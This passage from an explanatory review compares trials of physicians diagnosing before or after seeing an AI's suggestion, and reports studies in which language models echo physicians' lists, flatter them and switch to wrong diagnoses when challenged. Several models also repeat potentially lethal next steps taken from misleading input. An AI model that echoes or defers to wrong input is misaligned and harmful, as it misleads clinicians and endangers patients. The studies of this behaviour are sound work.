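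The AI group also started unexpectedly low. Its members were right 25.4% of the time before seeing any suggestion, compared with 37.2% for the control group on the same task. Chance or the AI group's somewhat shorter experience (a median of 10 years compared with 15) may explain the gap, but people who know that help is coming may also try less hard on their first answer. If so, that answer is not quite the independent judgment that the design is meant to record, and the correction rate includes errors that a physician working alone would not have made. The 20-point difference between the groups is therefore a safer estimate of the benefit than the 32-point rise within the AI group.

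*Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared the same physicians' diagnoses before and after they saw a model's output, with no separate control group. The 42 orthopaedic physicians in China, 27 of intermediate rank and 15 senior, read 40 short cases, each describing a different rare disease. They gave one diagnosis per case without consulting references. Later the same day, they saw the output of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, which gave a main diagnosis, five alternatives and a brief rationale. The researchers warned them that the output might be wrong and asked them to diagnose all 40 cases again.

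Average accuracy rose from 42% to 69% among intermediate physicians and from 59% to 83% among senior ones. Li and colleagues also published the counts of changed answers, which give both rates exactly. Of 1,680 pairs of answers, 808 were right both times, 435 went from wrong to right, 437 were wrong both times and none went from right to wrong. That makes *c* = 435/872, or 0.50, and *m* = 0.

The senior and intermediate physicians gained about the same number of points, but the senior physicians had fewer errors to correct. They corrected 60% of their errors, while the intermediate physicians corrected 46%. Perhaps experience helps physicians recognise a correct diagnosis that they did not reach themselves. However, Li and colleagues found no significant difference in benefit between the ranks, and they warn that their study was too small to rule one out.

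The misleading rate of zero is only partly reassuring, because physicians had few correct answers that Claude could have made wrong. Claude's main diagnosis was wrong for only four of the 40 diseases, and most physicians in both groups had already misdiagnosed those four. In one of the four cases, physicians did more than copy Claude. For asphyxiating thoracic dystrophy, a rare skeletal disease, Claude gave the wrong main diagnosis but included the right one among its alternatives, and most of the senior physicians chose correctly after reading the list.

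Strict scoring may have inflated the number of corrections. A physician who wrote "dystonia" for a patient with primary hereditary dystonia got no credit. If the physician then copied the full name from Claude's output, the change would count as a correction, although the first answer was already close.

### The second-look problem

A physician who revises an answer has also had a second chance to think about the case. The physician might notice the man's recent knee operation on a second reading even if the model doesn't mention embolism. So a change between the first and second answers may not be due to the model.

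The physician who starts at 60% accuracy and finishes at 70% might have improved somewhat by rereading the cases without a model. If rereading alone had corrected 10% of the wrong diagnoses and made 2% of the right ones wrong, accuracy would have risen to 62.8%. The model would then account for about 7 of the 10 points gained, and rereading for the rest. To measure the effect of rereading, researchers need a control group that records a diagnosis, rereads the case without the model for a similar time, and gets the same invitation to revise.

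Neither study had a control group that answered twice without the model. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their result may overestimate the model's contribution, since physicians could remember their first impressions and their doubts about particular cases. They suggest a longer gap between the rounds or a fresh set of cases. With a longer gap, physicians would remember less of the first round but would still see each case twice. Bentegeac and colleagues' randomised control group answered only once. The 20-point difference between their groups doesn't depend on the AI group's low starting point, but it still combines the effect of GPT-5 with that of a second look.

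How much this matters probably depends on why the physician was wrong. Rereading the case can help a physician who overlooked the knee operation, but not one who never learned about the disease. Many errors in Li and colleagues' study probably came from not knowing the disease, because most orthopaedic physicians rarely see these conditions. No diagnosis changed from right to wrong, which also suggests that the physicians weren't diagnosing the cases afresh, since that would have produced at least a few slips.

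In the 2014 trial of early and late lists, GPs in the late group had a second look and a list of suggestions, but they scored only about two points higher than GPs who had neither. This suggests that, unless the list did harm, the second look didn't help much, although the trial's margin of error leaves room for a modest effect.

Even if the whole procedure works, it matters to a hospital which part produces the gain. If most of the gain came from the second look, the hospital could get it by asking physicians to pause and reread the case, without the risk that a model's answer leads them to abandon a correct diagnosis.

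### A recommendation, and an AI that got worse

Bihorac (2026), in *When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis*, reports that W. Michael Brode advises physicians to form an assessment before consulting AI, in a 2026 review in *JAMA Internal Medicine*. Brode also asks developers to design software that gives physicians the chance to do this. A physician can't easily go first if a list of diagnoses appears as soon as the record opens.

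Bihorac, a physician who teaches AI in medicine, makes a similar argument based on how trainees are taught. On a ward round, a senior physician can ask a trainee which finding suggested a diagnosis, and the answer is most informative if the senior physician has not yet given a diagnosis. Before hospitals buy a diagnostic tool, Bihorac wants them to ask for a demonstration in which the physician and the AI each record an impression before seeing the other's.

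The clearest contrary evidence comes from a study of heart sounds. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) recruited 48 participants. They call all of them physicians, though 18 were final-year medical students. Each participant classified 40 recordings as normal or abnormal with advice from an AI that was not a language model. Half saw the AI's verdict before listening. The other half listened, recorded a verdict and their confidence in it, then saw the AI's verdict and could revise their own.

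The instructions gave the AI's accuracy as 96%, but the researchers had edited its verdicts so that it was right on 90% of the first ten recordings, then 60%, then 50%, and on none of the last ten. In that last block they also paired each sound with the visual display of a different recording, as a further sign that something was wrong. They expected the participants who committed first to notice the decline and override the bad advice more often.

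Participants who committed first did no better overall. Across both groups, accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. In the last block, participants who saw the AI's verdict first were right 65% of the time, compared with 52% for those who committed first, the opposite of the prediction. Each group had only 24 people and scores varied widely, so the 95% interval for the difference is about −2 to 27 points. The result is therefore weak evidence that committing first does harm, but better evidence that it does not reliably protect against a failing AI.

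Among participants who committed first, the accuracy of their first answers did not decline significantly over the four blocks. From the second block onwards, these answers were more accurate than their final ones, so they would have done better to ignore the AI. Their confidence in their first answers fell anyway. Afterwards, only 12.5% of all participants mentioned in response to an open question that the AI had become less reliable, and only 37.5% said so when the researchers asked directly whether the system had changed.

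Comparing two answers does not show which is right. Suppose a participant is right on 75% of recordings and believes the AI's stated accuracy of 96%. If their errors are independent, only the AI is right on 24% of recordings (0.96 × 0.25), and only the participant is right on 3% (0.04 × 0.75). When they disagree, the odds are therefore 8 to 1 that the AI is right, so a participant who reasons carefully will usually adopt its answer. The participants may have erred by trusting the stated accuracy for too long, and recording an answer first does not correct that.

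The task was also unusually hard on this design. There were only two possible verdicts, and the AI was always wrong in the last block, so it contradicted every right first answer and agreed with every wrong one. Any change of mind it prompted there replaced a right answer with a wrong one. With an open differential, a model can be wrong in its first choice and still list the right disease further down, as Claude did with asphyxiating thoracic dystrophy. Few real systems fall from 90% accuracy to zero within 40 cases. The experiment therefore tests physicians as a safeguard against malfunction more than it tests their everyday work with a good model.

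Schlicker and colleagues give other reasons for having physicians answer first. Making an independent assessment may help physicians maintain their diagnostic skills, though it takes extra time. They also suggest that hospitals and developers, who can monitor a system across many patients, are better placed than a busy physician to detect a malfunction. Records of physicians' first answers would help them do this. If physicians are right on 75% of recordings and errors are independent, they should disagree about 30% of the time with an AI that is 90% accurate, and 75% of the time with one that is always wrong. A hospital that logged both answers could detect a rise in disagreements even if no physician noticed the malfunction. When the AI answers first, its errors also influence the physicians' answers, so the rise is harder to see.

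## Experiments that compare the two orders directly

Bentegeac and colleagues tested only one order, so their trial could not show which works better. Everett and colleagues compared both orders with 70 US physicians between December 2024 and January 2025.

### How the trial worked

Of the 70 physicians, 39 were residents and 31 were fully trained, and almost all worked in internal medicine. They joined online in groups of up to five and had an hour for up to six vignettes. The vignettes and the 19-point scoring came from the 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues. Four of the 19 points are for decisions a physician would act on, with two for the final diagnosis and two for the next steps.

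The model was a version of GPT-4 with detailed instructions for working with a physician. To broaden the physicians' thinking, the researchers had it rank five possible diagnoses and suggest seven next steps, though the physicians had to give only three of each. The model could then show its answers beside the physician's and discuss the case.

The 27 physicians in the model-first group pasted each vignette into the system first and wrote their answers while viewing its output. The 43 in the clinician-first group first wrote their answers using conventional resources without AI. They then pasted their answers and the vignette into the system, read its output, and revised or kept their answers. Graders who did not know which group each case came from scored 254 finished cases, 108 from the model-first group and 146 from the clinician-first group.

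### A small overall difference and a larger one on decisions

Physicians averaged 85% in the model-first order, 82% in the clinician-first order and 75% with conventional resources alone.

| | Model-first lead over clinician-first | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Total score | 3.0 points | −1.7 to 7.6 |
| Final diagnosis and next steps | 8.9 points | 1.1 to 16 |
| Evidence for and against each diagnosis | 0.4 points | −2.0 to 2.6 |

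*Differences in percentage points, from Everett and colleagues.*

The 3-point lead in total score could easily be due to chance. The researchers had planned the trial to detect a difference of 10 points. It turned out somewhat more precise than planned, but the width of the interval implies a standard error of about 2.4 points. With that error, a true difference of 3 points would reach statistical significance only about a quarter of the time. A trial would need roughly five times as many physicians to detect it four times out of five.

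The trial is fairly good evidence that, as tested here, the clinician-first order was not better by more than about 2 points. But the result is also consistent with a model-first lead of 7 points, which is as much as the clinician-first group gained from using the model. The trial therefore does not show that the two orders are equally good.

The model-first physicians' lead on the final diagnosis and next steps matters more to patients. This part of the score has only four points, so a lead of 8.9 percentage points equals about one extra point in every three cases, for example for choosing a more useful test. The two groups did about equally well on the evidence, so a chatbot's thoroughness in listing findings doesn't explain the difference between the orders, though it may have inflated both groups' lead over conventional resources.

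This is the trial's best evidence for letting the model answer first, but it is weaker than the interval suggests. The decision score was one of several secondary outcomes, and the more outcomes researchers test, the likelier it is that one looks significant by chance. The researchers also compared decision scores with a t-test across cases, which treats one physician's four cases as if four different physicians had answered them. If a physician who does well on one case tends to do well on the next, the trial contains less information than the number of cases implies. With *k* cases per physician and a correlation *r* between the scores of the same physician, the variance of the average grows by a factor of about

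1 + (*k* − 1)*r*

Here *k* is about 3.6, so a correlation of only about 0.15 would make the interval reach zero. The analysis of the total score did account for differences between physicians.

### What a second opinion changed

In the clinician-first group, the score for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases (36%) after the physician read the model's output and fell in 12 (8%). Most of these changes were small, but in eight cases the score rose from zero to the full four points. Only one case lost more than a point. The average gain was 14.9 percentage points. Physicians already had full marks in 61 cases, so the score rose in about three-fifths of the cases where it could.

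The score combines the diagnosis with the next steps and gives partial credit, so these shares are not correction and misleading rates. If a physician named embolism both times but replaced an unhelpful blood test with a scan, the case would count as improved. The changes also include whatever the physicians would have gained from a second look without the model.

The model alone scored higher than either group. The paper reports the model's mean score, 87%, in the results and its median, 89.5% rounded up to 90%, in the abstract. The abstract compares this median with the physicians' means, which makes the model's lead look larger than it was. The model's mean was 2 percentage points above the model-first group's and 5 above the clinician-first group's.

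Both figures come from 30 of the model's outputs, five for each vignette. Graders counted only the first three diagnoses and the first three next steps in each output. A physician in the model-first group who copied these would have scored about 87% on average. The group's 85% is therefore no evidence that the physicians improved on the model's answers, although it doesn't show that they copied them either. At least one physician did check what the system wrote, and objected when it described a patient with a temperature of 99.6 °F (37.6 °C) as having a fever. The system then withdrew the statement.

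### Time and conversation

Cases took an average of 631 seconds in the model-first group and 688 in the clinician-first group, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.11). Six physicians in the clinician-first group did not always follow the procedure, and some pasted in the vignette without their own answers. Excluding these six raised the clinician-first average to 723 seconds and made the difference statistically significant. This is weak evidence, because the researchers decided on the analysis after seeing the data and it removes people from only one group. Still, answering twice probably takes longer than answering once.

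However, having physicians read the image first may add little time in some settings. In the study by Fogliato and colleagues, radiologists spent an average of 189 seconds per X-ray when they saw the AI's output from the start and 191 seconds when they read the image first. The study was small and the time per image varied widely, so a real difference can't be ruled out.

The order also seems to have affected how physicians talked to the model. In the clinician-first group, 14 of 43 physicians (33%) never wrote anything beyond the required input, compared with 3 of 27 (11%) in the model-first group. This may only mean that model-first physicians still had their answers to write and so had more to ask about. The 14 clinician-first physicians who wrote nothing more all changed at least one answer after reading the model's output, so they were not ignoring it.

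Physicians in the clinician-first group more often addressed the system like a colleague, with remarks such as "Yes, that is a great thought" and "Thanks for your help!" Everett and colleagues suggest that such differences could affect how much physicians trust the model, but the trial did not test this. In each group, at least 95% of physicians said they would use the tool in their daily work, though people who volunteer for a study of AI are probably more enthusiastic about it than most.

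### Order was not the only difference

No group worked without AI throughout, so the 75% for conventional resources is the average score of the clinician-first group's first answers. That group's gain of 6.8 points is therefore how much the same physicians improved between their first and second answers. The model-first group's gain of 9.9 points is measured against the clinician-first group's first answers, so it compares different physicians. There is little sign that expecting help made the clinician-first physicians try less hard on their first answers, since physicians with conventional resources in the 2024 trial had a median score of 74% on the same vignettes.

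The comparison between the two orders doesn't depend on that baseline, but the groups differed in more than order. The combined view appeared automatically after the model's output in the clinician-first group and was optional in the model-first group, so the difference of 3 points could come from either the order or the display. If the combined view helps physicians, it gave the clinician-first group an advantage, and the benefit of seeing the model's answer first is larger than the trial suggests. If it distracts them or reassures them about a wrong answer, the benefit is smaller, or there may be none. The system also failed to show the combined view in 10% of clinician-first cases.

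The model's answers probably also differed between the groups. In the clinician-first group, the system received the physician's answers with the vignette, and its list overlapped with the physician's more often than in the model-first group. A physician who had written "pneumonia, embolism, heart failure" for the man with the new knee might have got much the same list back. In Bentegeac and colleagues' trial, GPT-5's suggestion for each case was fixed in advance, so the physician's answer could not affect it. The clinician-first order might have done better against the model-first order if Everett and colleagues had also kept the model's answer independent of the physician's.

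A trial with four groups could separate the effect of order from the effect of the combined view. Researchers would randomly assign physicians to one of the two orders, with or without the combined view, and give the model only the vignette in every group. They could then measure the effect of order by comparing the two orders separately among physicians who had the combined view and among those who did not.

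A smaller concern is that Everett and colleagues randomised whole sessions, so everyone in a session used the same order. Each session had at most five people, so there were at least 15 sessions but perhaps not many more, and chance differences between groups tend to be larger when fewer units are randomised. For example, 56% of the model-first physicians came from one Boston hospital, Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, compared with 35% of the clinician-first physicians. The clinician-first physicians were also more likely to use generative AI at least weekly (42% compared with 33%), which might have helped them. The main analysis allowed for differences between physicians and between vignettes but not between sessions, so the published interval may somewhat understate the uncertainty.

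Everett and colleagues also try to explain why physicians gained so little from GPT-4 in the 2024 trial. They note that the model alone performed about as well in one trial as in the other, as did physicians with conventional resources, and they attribute the new gains to tailoring the system for collaboration. This is plausible, but other things changed too. Almost a third of the physicians in the 2024 trial had never used generative AI, compared with 8% in the new one. A member of the research team also began each new session by demonstrating how to paste the whole vignette into the system, whereas physicians in 2024 had to work out for themselves what to ask. If having to do so held them back, a short demonstration with ordinary GPT-4 might have achieved much of the gain, but neither trial included a group that tested this.

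### The PULSE study

The other direct comparison with a language model used much harder cases. Huang, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent*, collected 82 real cases of rare hormonal and related diseases. They built a system called PULSE around a language model trained further on medical text. PULSE drew up eight lists of possible diagnoses, merged them, searched the medical literature for the ten strongest candidates, and used what it found to give a final ranking.

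Physicians gave a main diagnosis and three alternatives for each case. PULSE's main diagnosis was right in 57% of cases. Without help, a senior specialist was right in 66%, five junior specialists averaged 35%, and residents averaged 23%. The five junior specialists then diagnosed the cases again after seeing PULSE's output. Another three junior specialists and three residents used PULSE while making their diagnoses.

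| | Clinician-first: 5 junior specialists | Concurrent: 3 junior specialists | Concurrent: 3 residents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main diagnosis right | 48–56% | 45–60% | 49–62% |
| Correlation with PULSE | 0.72–0.88 | 0.29–0.60 | 0.39–0.75 |

*Lowest and highest figures for individual physicians, from Huang and colleagues.*

Accuracy was similar in the two orders. The residents did about as well as the specialists, although residents without help were much less accurate. This suggests that concurrent use helped the least experienced physicians a great deal, but the average for unaided residents seems to come from other residents, so we can't say how much these three residents improved.

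The correlation in the PULSE study is surprising because physicians who had committed to their own diagnosis ended up closer to the model than those who saw its answer from the start. If physicians anchor on the first answer they see, the opposite should happen. Fogliato and colleagues found a small difference in the direction that anchoring predicts.

Huang and colleagues describe the correlation as agreement between the physicians' diagnoses and PULSE's, but their figures are consistent with a correlation between whether the physician is right and whether PULSE is right on each case. It is 1 if both are right on exactly the same cases, and 0 if the physician does equally well on the cases PULSE got right and the cases it got wrong. For example, if PULSE is right on 47 of the 82 cases, a specialist is right on 39, and both are right on 37, the correlation is 0.72, the lowest value in the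 clinician-first group. Cases that both get wrong count as agreement even if the physician and PULSE name different diseases, and in the clinician-first group both were wrong in about 40% of cases.

Each clinician-first specialist was right when PULSE was wrong, or wrong when PULSE was right, on 6% to 15% of cases, compared with 12% to 37% for the concurrent users. After seeing PULSE's output, none of the clinician-first specialists was as accurate as PULSE. At least two concurrent users did better than PULSE, though only by two and four cases.

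The clinician-first specialists moved towards PULSE partly by correcting mistakes, fixing 35% to 47% of their wrong diagnoses. The published scores suggest that some specialists also gave up right diagnoses fairly often when PULSE was wrong, although Huang and colleagues write that physicians rarely did so. The specialist with the highest correction rate, 47.2%, must have corrected 25 of 53 wrong diagnoses, because no other fraction fits the scores. This specialist started with 29 right diagnoses and would have finished with 54 if none had been lost. Nobody in the group finished with more than 46, so at least eight of the 29 must have become wrong, a misleading rate of at least 28%.

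Physicians can still give up a right answer after committing to it. They did so far more often in the PULSE study than in the kidney and bone disease studies, where physicians who committed first lost almost none of their right answers. PULSE could mislead them more often because its main diagnosis was wrong in 43% of cases, far more often than Claude's was for the bone diseases.

### Why committing first might increase agreement

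A physician may have good reason to move towards the model's answer. If a specialist is right 35% of the time and PULSE 57%, and their errors are independent, only PULSE is right in about 37% of cases and only the specialist in about 15%. A specialist who knew this would often switch when the two disagreed, and the resulting agreement would not be anchoring. The radiologists in Fogliato and colleagues' study were nearly as accurate as their AI, so they had much less reason to switch, and they rarely did.

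The procedure may also have drawn attention to PULSE's answer. When the specialists returned to a case, PULSE's output was the only new information, and they had to decide whether it should change their minds. Concurrent users had to read the output along with a long case record and did not have to compare it with a view of their own, so they could skim it or use it only for ideas. Huang and colleagues think that concurrent users treated PULSE as one more source of information and kept their independent judgment. This may be right, but concurrent users also got more cases wrong that PULSE had right (7% to 24% of all cases), so some of this apparent independence may have been a failure to use good advice.

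The difference may instead come from the physicians themselves. The comparison included only 11 physicians, none of them used both orders, and the paper does not describe random assignment. Only the concurrent group included residents. Without help, the specialists' accuracy ranged from 15% to 46%. Within the concurrent group, the correlation ranged from 0.29 to 0.75, so two people using the same order could differ by more than the gap between the groups. If the three concurrent specialists happened to be sceptical of AI, the study would have produced much the same result whichever order they used.

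The study therefore offers some evidence that committing first does not guarantee a final answer independent of the model's, but it does not establish that committing first generally makes physicians follow a model more closely. An experiment in which each physician used both orders on different cases, with the sequence assigned at random, would remove most of the uncertainty about whether differences between the physicians explain the result.

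### An experiment that favoured committing first

*Designing AI-Based Work Processes* describes an experiment in which physicians thought aloud while diagnosing cases. Some saw the AI's advice after giving an initial diagnosis, some saw it alongside the clinical information, and some got no advice. Everett and colleagues date the work to 2022, so the AI was probably not a language model.

Physicians who saw the advice after making an initial diagnosis were the most accurate, and those with no advice were the least. The first group were also the best calibrated, meaning their confidence matched their accuracy most closely. They examined the clinical information more thoroughly and engaged more with the AI's reasons. They were better at telling right advice from wrong than physicians who saw the advice alongside the case, and they gained more from good advice that contradicted their first diagnosis.

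This is what supporters of the clinician-first order would predict, and it conflicts with the direction of Everett and colleagues' results. Thinking aloud may partly explain the difference. A physician who must talk through a disagreement with the AI is less likely to ignore it or give in without a reason, whereas in ordinary work nothing prevents either. The form of the advice may matter too. In Everett and colleagues' trial, the model read the physician's answers before giving its own, so physicians in the clinician-first group may have seen fewer useful disagreements. If committing first helps because physicians can then compare two independent opinions, that trial weakened the benefit by showing the model the physician's opinion first.

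Experiments outside medicine have had mixed results. Fogliato and colleagues cite two in which ordinary people made predictions with an algorithm's help. Requiring a prediction before showing the algorithm's recommendation improved performance slightly in one experiment, but the order made no detectable difference in the other.

### Newer trials

Newer studies have mostly tested whether a model helps, using a single arrangement. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered 736 questions in all, both unaided and with a language model's help. Accuracy rose from 71% to 83%. When a physician's unaided answer was right and the model's was wrong, the physician kept the right answer about 65% of the time, so the physicians in the PULSE study who gave up right diagnoses were not unusual. But the 2026 study had no group that saw the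 model's answer first, so it can't show whether the order made physicians more or less likely to give up a right answer.

*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* tests concurrent use in conditions closer to practice. A voice-based system made suggestions during simulated consultations while physicians were still gathering information, so it could change which questions they asked. If the model helps mainly by changing those questions, the comparisons by Everett and Huang and their colleagues understate the advantage of letting it answer first, because they gave physicians the findings in advance.

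## When the model anchors on the physician

The clinician-first order keeps the model from influencing the physician's first diagnosis, but that diagnosis can still influence the model. This could have happened in Everett and colleagues' trial, where the system received the physician's answers along with the vignette.

Everything in a language model's input can affect its answer. Telling the model to ignore the physician's list doesn't remove the list from the input, so the diseases the physician named may still be more likely to appear in the answer. The result is echoing, in which the model repeats the physician's diagnoses or plans as if it had reached them independently.

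Training may make this worse. Developers often refine chat models using people's ratings of their answers, and Everett and colleagues note that people may rate agreement and flattery more highly than correction. A model trained on such ratings can become sycophantic, siding with the user even when the user is wrong. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* distinguishes sycophancy from echoing. If the model writes "You're right, this is pneumonia", the physician can see that it is agreeing. But an echoed list looks like one the model produced on its own, so the physician may count it as a second opinion.

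### The overlap in the Everett trial

The trial's system had instructions to analyse each case independently "BEFORE making any consideration of the physician's input". The researcher who ran the sessions noticed in the transcripts that the system did not seem to follow them, so Everett and colleagues checked after the trial. They drew 58 cases at random, 29 from each group, all from two of the six vignettes.

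All the physicians' lists in this comparison came from the clinician-first group, who wrote them before seeing any model output. For that group's 29 cases, the researchers looked for the physician's three diagnoses in the analysis the model wrote after reading them. For the 29 model-first cases, they looked for clinician-first physicians' diagnoses in an analysis the model had written from the same vignette alone. The model-first figure is therefore a baseline for how often a model and a physician independently arrive at the same diagnoses, and doesn't show how closely physicians followed the model.

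All three of the physician's diagnoses appeared in the model's analysis in 3% of the model-first cases (1 of 29) and 48% of the clinician-first cases (14 of 29). All three of the physician's next steps appeared in 24% and 52% of cases, respectively. The model-first rate may be higher for next steps than for diagnoses because the model suggested seven steps, which left more room for a match with the physician's three.

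This was an unplanned analysis of two vignettes, and GPT-4o judged which items matched. But a later simulation had a similar result. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* tested GPT-4o on the trial's vignettes, with and without 67 of the physicians' actual submissions. At least three of the physician's diagnoses appeared in the model's list in 8.3% of runs without the submission and 79.4% with it.

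Even with complete overlap, the model could add two diagnoses to the physician's three, because it listed five in the trial. The two additions may be useful, but the three repeated diagnoses no longer give the physician much information.

### What agreement is worth

Suppose a physician's leading diagnosis is right 60% of the time, and an independent model agrees with it in 80% of the cases where the physician is right and 10% of those where the physician is wrong. Agreement is eight times as common when the physician is right, so it multiplies the odds that the diagnosis is right by 8. The odds rise from 1.5 to 1 to 12 to 1, which is a 92% chance of being right.

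Now suppose the model echoes the physician in a fraction *e* of cases, whether the physician is right or wrong, and works independently in the rest. The likelihood ratio for agreement becomes

(*e* + 0.80(1 − *e*)) / (*e* + 0.10(1 − *e*))

If *e* is one half, the model agrees with the physician in 90% of the cases where the physician is right and 55% of the cases where the physician is wrong. The ratio of these rates falls from 8 to about 1.6, so agreement raises the physician's chance of being right only to 71%. A physician who assumes the model reads the case independently would put that chance at 92%.

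Echoing also removes warnings. Out of 100 cases, the physician is wrong in 40, and the independent model disagrees in 36 of those 40. The model that echoes half the time disagrees in only 18. Its disagreement is just as informative, because with either model the physician is right in a quarter of the cases where the two disagree. So a physician can still take disagreement seriously when the model has read their list, but should give little weight to agreement.

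An echo rate of one half is plausible. If the model in the Everett trial either copied the physician's whole list or worked independently, it would have had to copy about 46% of the time to raise complete overlap from 3% to 48%. This estimate is crude because a real model can also copy part of a list.

### Expert and misleading lists

Echoing matters most when the physician is wrong. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* tested this with 61 difficult cases published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The researchers ran eight models: OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, Google's Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3 Pro, and the open models Qwen3-80B and Llama 3.3 70B. Most can be set to reason for longer or shorter before answering, so the researchers tested 21 variants.

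Each variant diagnosed each case 20 times from the vignette alone, 20 times with an expert's list and 20 times with a misleading one. The expert's list came from the published discussion of the case and included the right diagnosis. The researchers made the misleading list by deleting the right diagnosis and replacing the recommended next steps with poor ones that an inexperienced physician might suggest. They instructed the model not to mimic the clinician.

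With the expert's list, the share of runs in which the model's own list included the right diagnosis rose by 20.4 percentage points on average, and the gain was significant for all 21 variants. With the misleading list, this share fell by 5.4 points on average, and the loss was significant for 14 variants. GPT-4o lost 29.8 points, Llama 17.2 and GPT-5 without reasoning 10.4, while Gemini 3 Pro lost almost nothing.

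The misleading list left out the right disease, but included no argument against it and no added tempting wrong one. GPT-4o often found the right disease when it had only the vignette, then omitted it after reading the list. For the man with the new knee, a physician who hasn't thought of embolism could make the model less likely to mention it.

Real physicians' lists had a similar effect on some cases. In 25 of the submissions from the Everett trial, the physician had missed the right diagnosis. GPT-4o received these submissions unedited. On one vignette, the model's list included the right diagnosis in 90% of runs without the physicians' answers and 2% with them. On another, the share fell from 100% to 78%. On the other three vignettes with such submissions, it stayed at 100%, so the effect seems to depend heavily on the case.

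Some models' training data may have included the published journal cases. The researchers argue that this would make a model more likely to keep the right answer, in which case the harm is greater than they measured.

### Harmful next steps

Physicians rated 246 of the next steps in the misleading lists as potentially harmful, using a World Health Organization scale that runs from mild harm to death. For the man with the new knee, such a step might be sending him home with antibiotics and no scan. The researchers counted a step as echoed if it appeared in at least one of a model's 20 runs. By this measure, GPT-4o echoed 21 of the 27 steps that could cause or hasten death, while Gemini 3 Pro at its high reasoning setting echoed three. Most variants echoed fewer steps as the potential harm increased, but GPT-4o echoed about 90% of the steps in each of the mild, moderate and severe categories.

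These counts include steps that a model would have suggested anyway. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, repeated 39% of the mildly harmful steps, but the misleading list raised its overall overlap with the harmful steps by only about half a percentage point, compared with 34 points for GPT-4o. Some of Gemini 3 Pro's apparent echoing is therefore its own error, which hiding the physician's plan would not fix.

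### When the physician argues

The researchers also tested what happens when a physician disputes the model's answer. They asked each model to choose a final diagnosis from its list. A simulated clinician then argued for the right diagnosis if the model had chosen wrongly, or for a plausible wrong one if it had chosen correctly.

| | Loss after a misleading list (points) | Switched to the right diagnosis | Switched to the wrong diagnosis |
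|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 29.8 | 100% | 97% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 17.2 | 100% | nearly 100% |
| Qwen3-80B, no reasoning | 11.7 | 94% | 75% |
| GPT-5, no reasoning | 10.4 | 86% | 46% |
| GPT-5, with more reasoning | 1.7–4.4 | 26–28% | 6–7% |
| Qwen3-80B, with reasoning | 3.9 | 12% | 7% |

*Selected variants, from* Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations. *The first column concerns whether the right diagnosis appeared anywhere on the model's list.*

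GPT-4o switched to the physician's diagnosis almost every time, so its agreement is almost no evidence that the physician was right. More reasoning made GPT-5 less likely to switch, whether the physician argued for a right diagnosis or a wrong one. With more reasoning, it was about four times as likely to switch to a right diagnosis as to a wrong one, so its agreement after an argument is evidence that the physician is right. But it also kept about three-quarters of its own errors when the physician argued for the right answer.

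How the physician should phrase an objection depends on the model. When the physician gave reasons for the wrong diagnosis, GPT-5 switched to it in 46% of runs, up from 17% without reasons. Claude Sonnet 4.5 switched in 43% of runs with reasons, down from 74% without them. The researchers suggest that Claude may examine reasons critically but treat a bare assertion as an authoritative judgment, though their experiment could not test this. The quality of the suggestion mattered for most models, but in 79% of runs GPT-4o adopted a diagnosis that an experienced clinician would not have considered.

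### Who is speaking, and newer models

A physician's opinion can sway a model more than the same opinion from someone else. In *ROUNDS*, Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave seven models 1,035 cases and, after each diagnosis, presented a wrong alternative as the view of either experienced clinicians or medically untrained neighbours. Every model was less accurate after the clinicians' message than after the neighbours', by 4.6 to 38.2 points. The two messages also differed in other wording, so the researchers tested GPT-5-mini with messages that differed only in how they described the source. Its accuracy was still lower after the clinicians' opinion (65%) than after the neighbours' (72%).

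Deferring to clinicians can be reasonable, since they are right more often than neighbours. But models trained for medicine were no better at telling when to defer. On the largest set of cases, whether the source was a clinician or a neighbour made a difference of 20 to 38 points for the four medical models and 5 to 15 points for the three general ones.

Some newer models seem harder to sway, although the evidence comes from a test of patients' opinions, not physicians'. In *The Patient Is Always Right?* (Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues, 2026), a simulated patient insisted three times on a wrong diagnosis close to the right one, without adding any findings. Nine models adopted it as their leading diagnosis in 32% of conversations on average. The two best performers, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, did so in 10.7% and 15.7%. These were the free models in the two most widely used chat assistants,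 and stronger models may do better. A physician's opinion might also sway models more than a patient's, as it did in the tests by Fang and colleagues.

GPT-5.6 Luna sometimes abandoned its original diagnosis without adopting the patient's. It changed its leading diagnosis in 41.5% of these conversations, mostly to one that the patient had not proposed. Many of the cases were hard, so some changes may have been improvements. But the patient had given no new evidence, and a physician who sees the model change its diagnosis after a challenge can easily assume that there was a good reason for the change.

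### When the physician's input helps

The reason to show the model the physician's list is that it often contains something useful. The expert's list moved the right diagnosis to first place more often in all 21 variants. Fang and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini was right 59% of the time when clinicians' advice named only a wrong diagnosis and 83% when it named both the wrong diagnosis and the right one. They suggest that a model can recognise a right answer more easily than it can produce one. Li and colleagues' senior physicians may likewise have recognised right answers in Claude's list of alternatives.

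Models also use agreement among clinicians. In a small test on 50 cases, Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy rose from 62% when one of five clinicians supported the right diagnosis to 96% when four did. Independent physicians who agree are more likely to be right, so following the majority can be sensible.

But the average gain of 20.4 points from an expert's list overstates the benefit to the physician. That gain arose when the right diagnosis was already on the physician's list, and the model could produce much of it simply by copying. A model can still help such a physician by moving the disease from third place to first. But physicians need the model most when their list lacks the right disease, and sharing such a list made most models worse. The two averages therefore can't simply be weighed against each other.

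A designer can give the model every finding at the start and hold back the physician's conclusions until the model has answered. If the physician notices that the man's calf is swollen, the model should be given that finding, because it is evidence the model cannot get any other way. Telling the model that the physician suspects pneumonia adds no new finding.

### A blind first pass

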